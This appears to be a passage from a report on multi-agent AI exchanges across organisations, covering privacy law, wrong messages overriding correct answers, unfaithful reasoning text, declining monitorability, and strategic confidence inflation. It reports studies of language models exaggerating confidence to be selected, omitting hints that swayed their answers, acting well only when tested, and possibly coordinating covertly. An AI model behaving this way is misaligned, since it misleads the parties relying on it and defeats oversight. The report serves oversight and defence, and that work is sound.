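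Adding noise to the total inside the secure calculation limits these inferences and takes less noise than the local method, in which each party adds its own. With ten parties, the local method makes the typical error in the total about 3.2 times (√10) as large as a single draw of noise of the same size would. However, adding the noise inside the calculation requires the parties to trust the protocol instead of protecting themselves individually.

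### How the law treats the messages

A message may still be personal data even when technical measures limit what it discloses. Libon and colleagues argue that a chatbot's reasoning text may be personal data of the user who asked the question. The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and Quebec's privacy law has a similar definition. From this, they infer that users could claim a copy of the reasoning and take it to another provider. The text is plausibly personal data whenever it discusses an identifiable person. The right to take it elsewhere is less certain, because the GDPR's right to transfer data covers only what a person has "provided", and a model's inferences don't easily fit that description. Libon and colleagues are computer scientists, and they cite no court that has adopted their argument.

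The EU's highest court has ruled on a closely related question. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, an EU agency called the Single Resolution Board collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their identities with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. In September 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the court decided three points:

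- A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it.
- Pseudonymised data aren't personal data for everyone in all cases, because the recipient may be unable to identify anyone.
- The sender's duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the sender knew when it collected them, not on what the recipient can work out.

The ruling, *Case C-413/23 P* (2025), sent the dispute back to a lower court. It interprets the data protection rules for EU institutions, which closely follow the GDPR. It strengthens the specialist's argument that its copy of the knee description isn't personal data, but the clinic would still have to tell the patient that it sends out such descriptions. If the description quotes a physician's opinion, it may also be personal data about the physician.

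The legislation may change. Tar (2026) reported in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* that a draft from September 2026 would state that pseudonymised data aren't personal for an organisation that can't identify the individual. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation. The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

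## Partners that are wrong, persuasive or self-interested

Limits on disclosure protect the sender of a message but make the message harder for the recipient to check. A clinic that can't open an insurer's files or inspect its model can judge only the message itself. The insurer may be honestly mistaken, or it may benefit from an answer that is bad for the clinic.

### Wrong messages that replace right answers

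In theory, an extra message can't hurt a recipient that is free to ignore it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models ignore a partner's mistakes when they have good evidence of their own. One model, usually GPT-4o-mini, wrote a draft answer with reasons. A second model, the receiver, had the documents or database description it needed and wrote the final answer. The researchers kept the question and evidence fixed and either hid the draft, showed it as written, or rewrote it to support the opposite conclusion. They tested five receivers on 750 questions from five benchmarks, covering database queries, multi-step questions about documents, and reading comprehension.

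The researchers counted a question as solvable if the receiver got it right without the message in at least two of three runs. Across receivers and benchmarks, the message turned the right answer into a wrong one in 297 of 2,667 such cases, or 11.1%. The highest rate was 32%, for Kimi K2.6 on database queries. They examined 82 of these reversals, and in 77 the receiver had adopted the partner's particular wrong answer.

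The 11.1% figure understates the danger of a wrong message because it includes questions on which the draft was right. In the database queries with GPT-4o-mini as receiver, the draft was wrong for 92 questions. The model solved 17 of these without the message but only 6 with it, a loss of 65%. Its loss rate over all the solvable database queries was 20.7%.

Messages also corrected many of the receivers' own mistakes. When receivers had evidence, the gains and losses nearly cancelled, with an average change in accuracy of −0.6 points and a plausible range from −4.1 to 3.3. An operator who saw only the average would conclude that the messages made no difference. On one set of multi-step questions, 22 wrong drafts from Kimi still led to better final answers, and the right answer appeared somewhere in the reasoning of 86% of them.

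Simple precautions did little. Calling the draft "unverified tool output" instead of a teammate's analysis made no significant difference, and neither did telling the receiver to prioritize the evidence. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some models on some questions and made others worse. Receivers that answered the question before seeing the draft still switched to its wrong answer.

Gong and colleagues examined the reasoning behind 60 reversals by two of the stronger models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi. In nearly all of them, the model cited relevant evidence and then gave the partner's wrong answer. One question asked which of two film directors is from the United States. DeepSeek wrote that Wayne Wang was born in Hong Kong and W. D. Richter in Connecticut, and that its teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", but then chose Wang "for consistency".

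Another question was when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa at football. The documents listed a league win in 2005 and a cup win in 2010. DeepSeek answered 2010 when it worked alone, but after reading a draft that gave the date as 2005, it quoted only the league win. Someone reading its reasoning without the documents would see an accurate quotation and no sign of the later match.

The receivers in these tests had complete, reliable evidence and questions with short, checkable answers. Parties with separate records often have only part of the evidence, so they have more reason to rely on a partner and are less likely to notice its mistakes.

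### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Agreement among several partners gives a recipient only weak evidence that their answer is right. Wang and Yang give an example in which three agents all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. One explains that the drug stimulates a receptor in the heart, another that it blocks a different receptor, and the third that it inhibits an enzyme. Only the second explanation is right, but a vote counts all three as support for the answer.

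To measure how common such mismatches are, Wang and Yang had three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answer about 1,000 medical questions, read one another's reasoning and answer again. When two copies chose the same answer, a program matched each step in one copy's reasoning with the closest step in the other's. It flagged pairs of steps that contradicted each other and scored the rest for similarity of meaning.

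On MedThink-Bench, the set with more answer options, contradictions fell from 14.4% to 5.4% of the matched steps after the debate, and similarity fell from 0.801 to 0.769. Wang and Yang call this the "consistency illusion", because the agents contradict each other less while their reasoning becomes less similar. On the other set, MedQA, the overall measure of alignment hardly changed.

The drop in contradictions is the less secure half of this result, because it reversed when Wang and Yang included the questions on which no two agents agreed. The alignment score is also a rough measure, since its correlation with the ratings of three medically trained annotators was only 0.26. Different reasoning is not always a fault either, as a clinic and an insurer ought to cite different facts. More worryingly, medical experts had listed reasoning steps for each question, and agents that debated covered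 8.6 percentage points fewer of them than agents that simply voted.

Wang and Yang propose a stricter message format. Each step states one claim and names the medical fact or guideline that supports it. In the second round, each agent must also agree with, disagree with or extend a specific claim by another agent, and say why. With this format, similarity on MedThink-Bench rose to 0.914 after the debate, and the agents recovered 5.4 of the 8.6 points.

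The format also changed the kinds of mismatch that remained. For each dataset, Wang and Yang looked at the 50 least aligned cases among those the group answered correctly. After ordinary debate, 11 cases on one dataset and 15 on the other included an agent that had adopted the majority answer without giving reasons, but none did with the new format. Cases with conflicting premises rose from 2 to 12 and from 1 to 15, probably because specific claims make conflicts easier to see. Seeing the conflicts helps a reviewer, but the format did not improve accuracy, which fell by 2.4 points with Qwen and 6.0 with Llama 3.3 70B. Neither change was statistically significant.

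### What a recipient can learn from reading

A recipient that judges a partner by its reasoning text usually relies on that text being faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt through the written steps to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, something in the prompt affects the answer directly, and the steps omit it.

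In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user favoured a certain option. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open models, and averaged 53.9% for hints about what the user wanted to hear. An insurer's prompt could similarly influence its model, for example by telling it to control costs, and the justification the model sent might still mention only clinical guidance.

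A partner that sends a tidy explanation instead of its raw reasoning may leave out most of its acknowledgements. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. These rates are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Models also differ in how much their answers depend on the steps they write. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models and found that the answers of general-purpose models depended on fewer than 18% of their stated steps. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason, the share was 74–88% on five of six tasks.

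Readers may learn less from the reasoning text of newer models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what three leading developers had disclosed by October 2026. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well a monitor could oversee GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning text, and said that the model could do many more tasks without writing any. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, although its reasoning remained legible. Anthropic's tests still found unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. The developers use different tests, so their results can't be used to rank the models.

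No single test detects every kind of unfaithful reasoning, according to Davies and Bearman. One kind of test adds something meant to sway the answer and checks whether the model mentions it, another alters the reasoning steps and checks whether the answer changes, and a third rewords the steps. All of these require access to the partner model and its raw reasoning, which the recipient of its messages normally doesn't have. The partner's own operator may not have the raw reasoning either. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, as of September 2026, OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic offered a mode that returned the raw text. The recipient also can't tell whether the partner edited the reasoning before sending it.

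A model can miss mistakes in another model's reasoning even when it has the full text and the right answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had three OpenAI models judge other models' analyses of possible security flaws in computer code. The judges saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer. Human reviewers had marked 34 of the analyses as incorrect, but the judges, by majority vote, marked only 4 of those as incorrect. The judges called analyses "partially correct" more than twice as often as the human reviewers did. When the instructions required them to quote the code that supported each part of a finding, they accepted almost nothing. A human expert with the same material agreed with the original reviewers much more closely than the judges did.

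Readers also have trouble telling which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured each step's effect by restarting small Qwen models 50 times from that point in their reasoning and counting how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark had no effect on the result, but the second led to a misplaced point and raised the chance of the model's final answer from 52% to 94%. Judge models that read the text had limited success at identifying the steps that mattered. Training a judge for the task helped a great deal when the final answer was wrong but much less when it was right. Reading the reasoning therefore seems more useful for tracing a known mistake than for confirming an answer that looks correct.

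A recipient can still use reasoning text as a list of claims to check. If the insurer writes that a plan allows 20 physiotherapy sessions a year, the clinic can look for that limit in the policy document. This check works even if the claim didn't influence the verdict.

### Inflated confidence

The discussion so far has covered only honest partners. FERA's weighting by uncertainty also assumes that partners are honest, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. But a party may want more influence because the group pays for useful answers, because being selected brings it business, or because it prefers a certain outcome.

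Rewarding accurate confidence scores reduces the incentive to exaggerate but doesn't remove it. Suppose a party reports confidence r, and y is 1 if its answer turns out to be right and 0 if not. A common reward is

score = 1 − (r − y)².

If the party's true chance of being right is q, reporting r instead of q lowers its average score by (r − q)². If the aggregator uses only answers with confidence above 0.70 and the party's true chance is 0.65, reporting 0.71 lowers its average score by just 0.0036, so the party gains by exaggerating whenever being selected is worth more than that. A larger penalty deters some exaggeration, but parties close enough to the cutoff will still gain from it.

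Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, found that language models reported higher confidence when they were competing to be selected. Six agents competed for two places, and the researchers told them how selection would affect their payoff. The agents reported confidence 0.218 higher, on average, than when they answered a neutral request, and 95.8% of those that could gain a place by exaggerating crossed the cutoff for selection. When the payoff also rewarded accurate scores, the increase was 0.070, and 51.6% still crossed the cutoff.

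In their remedy, the aggregator first deducts the benefit that a party gets from being selected, then charges the party for the place it takes from others and pays it according to whether its answer is right. If one place is available and the best rival's score is 0.70, a party that exaggerates a true chance of 0.65 to win the place would pay 0.70 and earn 0.65 on average, losing 0.05. A party with a true chance of 0.75 would gain 0.05. The reward for accurate scores removes any remaining reason for a party to misstate its chance of being right.

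The aggregator can check a random tenth of the answers and multiply the payments for those by ten. This leaves the average payment unchanged but makes individual payments vary more. The sample has to include answers below the selection cutoff, because otherwise a party could avoid checks by staying below it.

In a separate test, agents had a tool that showed the expected payoff of each possible report. When the only incentive was the reward for accurate scores, 75.3% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff, compared with 0.8% under the full scheme. A simpler version, without the charge for taking a place, had a rate of 2.1% and chose the ideal pair of agents more often (92.5% of cases against 85.5%). A small group could reasonably start with the simpler version.

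Both versions require the aggregator to know exactly what each party gains from selection. An insurer that saves thousands on a refused operation has an interest outside the scheme that the proof doesn't cover. Someone must also be able to verify the outcome of each answer, which may take months for a medical treatment.

### Why reputation is not enough

A party that expects to work with the same partners again has a reason to protect its reputation. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) examines how much this helps. In its model, a user can do a task herself or pay an agent a fee to try it. The agent knows its chance of success, reports high or low confidence, and collects the fee even if it fails. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic.

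One paper proves that a strategic agent never reports with complete honesty in equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck for any failure that followed a high-confidence report. The agent could then exaggerate without damaging its reputation for honesty.

An example with invented numbers shows what the user loses. A success is worth 10 to her, doing the task herself costs 4, and the agent's fee is 1. Delegating pays if the chance of success exceeds

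1 − (4 − 1)/10 = 0.7.

Half the tasks are easy for the agent, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. Honest reports let her delegate the easy half and gain 2 on each of those tasks. If the agent always reports high confidence, she can go only by the average chance of success, which is 60%, so she does best to delegate nothing. Knowing that the agent exaggerates doesn't help her, because its reports no longer separate the easy tasks from the hard ones.

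When Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's role and told it the true chance of success, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculate that this behaviour eliminated 68% of the gains from delegation. Of that loss, 71% came from missing information that even a fully sophisticated user could not recover.

Reputation is also incomplete because the user sees how an agent performs only when she delegates to it. An agent that expects to fail can therefore report low confidence and keep the failure off its record. Similarly, a clinic that consults a specialist only when the specialist sounds sure will not see how the specialist performs on other cases.

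### Withholding, slanted evidence and free-riding

A party can also mislead its partners without stating a false number. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe private information as a strategic asset that a selfish party has reason to protect. In their example, the seller of a used car knows more about it than the buyer does. Even an honest seller may lose the sale, because the buyer can't take the seller's description at face value. They point out that better AI may not solve such problems by default, since the problems arise from incentives rather than a lack of ability.

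Slanted evidence is hard to detect because every sentence in it can be true. A specialist network that earns money from injections could quote the one guideline that favours them and omit two that don't. Gong and colleagues' rewritten messages give some idea of how well this works on language models. The messages reversed each draft's conclusion but kept much of its content, including about 63% of the names, numbers and quotations on HotpotQA. The table gives the receiver's accuracy on HotpotQA in percent.

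| Original draft | No message | Original message | Message with the conclusion reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90.8 | 96.0 | 57.0 |
| Wrong | 57.4 | 37.0 | 66.7 |

In a stricter test, the researchers changed only the final answer and at most one sentence, so the rest of the reasoning still supported the right answer. On one set of multi-step questions, this led two of the three receivers to miss about a quarter of the questions they had previously got right. The change had almost no effect on database queries, where the evidence has a fixed structure.

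Verifiable disclosure is one possible remedy for withholding. Suppose four specialists have certified accuracy scores of 90, 80, 70 and 60, and a clinic assumes that anyone who stays silent has the average score of 75. The first two will publish their scores. The average of the silent ones is now 65, so the third publishes too, and the clinic can infer that the last one is the worst. Economists call this unravelling. It fails when parties have a good reason for silence, such as patient confidentiality. Scoring specialists on synthetic cases removes that reason because the cases contain no patient records.

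Hammond and colleagues point to peer prediction for cases where nobody can verify the truth. These methods reward each party according to how its report relates to the reports of others. Simply rewarding agreement would teach everyone to give the most popular answer, so the scoring is more elaborate. Peer prediction suits parties that judge the same evidence, but it offers little help when only the insurer knows what a plan covers, because nobody else has a report to compare with the insurer's.

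Free-riders use the group's answers without contributing much. In a system with several rounds, a party could skip its own work and reword the aggregator's last solution, which would look like independent confirmation. An operator can check for this by removing one party at a time and measuring how much accuracy falls. But two parties with the same useful knowledge would both look worthless on that test, because either can replace the other.

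### Who sees the exchange and who answers for it

People can read, store and search plain text, which makes oversight easier. Separate hosting removes much of this advantage because each party sees only its own part of the exchange. In the knee example, the clinic has its question and the final verdict, the specialist has a description and its own recommendation, and only the insurer has both conversations. None of them can read all three sets of files. If the patient goes without treatment because the insurer's agent mistook a missing rule for an exclusion, the clinic can say that it relied on the insurer, and the specialist can say that it approved the treatment. Hammond and colleagues note that developers test AI systems in isolation, even though the systems will increasingly interact. Each party may have tested its own agent carefully while nobody tested the three together. Hammond and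 colleagues also warn that models could coordinate covertly through text that looks innocent, so readable logs don't prove good conduct.

The parties can settle some of this in advance with a contract that names the organisation responsible for the final decision, the person who can overturn it, and an outside auditor who may read every party's logs after a serious error. Davies and Bearman similarly propose that AI developers give qualified outsiders access to raw reasoning under agreed terms.

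The logs also have to be compatible, so each message should have a case number, a time, the version of the model that wrote it, and a label marking the text as raw reasoning, a summary or an edited version. The sender and the recipient can each keep a keyed hash, like the clinic's patient token, of the message so that an auditor can confirm that neither side altered its copy.

### Checks a party can run itself

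A party can protect itself without a partner's cooperation by answering first. Its model answers from its own evidence, and ordinary code stores that answer before the partner's message arrives. The stored copy is essential because Gong and colleagues found that models that answered first still accepted a wrong message. The model's second answer therefore shouldn't simply replace the first. If the two differ, the code can send the case to a person or another model.

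Discarding every suspicious message would be a mistake, because many of them are right. Suppose that removing a wrong message raises accuracy by g points and removing a right one lowers it by l points. Removing the messages that a detector flags helps only if the share of flagged messages that are really wrong exceeds

l / (g + l).

On Gong and colleagues' database queries, g was 10.9 and l was 20.7, so at least 66% of the flagged messages had to be wrong for removing them to help. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of multi-step questions for which 87% of the drafts were right, the threshold was 94%. Of the messages flagged by their detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 92% were wrong on the database queries but only 35% were wrong on 2WikiMultihopQA. Removing the flagged messages raised accuracy from 40.0% to 46.0% on the database queries and lowered it from 74.2% to 73.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

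Giving the flagged questions to a different model, without the partner's message, worked better on both sets, scoring 49.3% and 76.9%. The replacement didn't have to come from another developer, but more capable models generally recovered more answers. Telling the original receiver exactly where the draft went wrong also helped, but a general warning helped much less.

Answering first is impossible when the partner has all the relevant evidence. The clinic, for example, can't work out for itself what a plan covers. It can instead mix in test questions with known answers, such as questions about synthetic members whose plans both sides have agreed on. A partner that gets 10% of such questions wrong has a 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, chance of answering 50 of them without a mistake. Detecting rarer problems takes more questions. A partner that slants 2% of its answers has a 36% chance of passing 50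 questions, and lowering that chance to 5% takes about 150.

Test questions should look like ordinary ones, because a partner that recognises them can behave well only when tested. They should also include cases where the partner's interests conflict with the recipient's. For example, an insurer's model may be reliable about cheap physiotherapy but less reliable about expensive operations.

The third check is a record of disagreements. For each one, the party logs its first answer, the partner's answer, its decision and, where possible, the outcome. The most useful entries are those where the party was right at first and the partner was wrong, because they show how often the party gives up a good answer. The log should also include a random sample of cases where the two agreed, since both may have been wrong.

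The direction of a partner's mistakes is also informative. If 11 of an insurer's 12 wrong verdicts were refusals, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because a fair coin lands heads at least 11 times in 12 tosses only about 0.3% of the time. But an agent that reports every missing rule as an exclusion would produce the same record without bad faith, so the clinic should first ask the insurer which rule it applied in each case.
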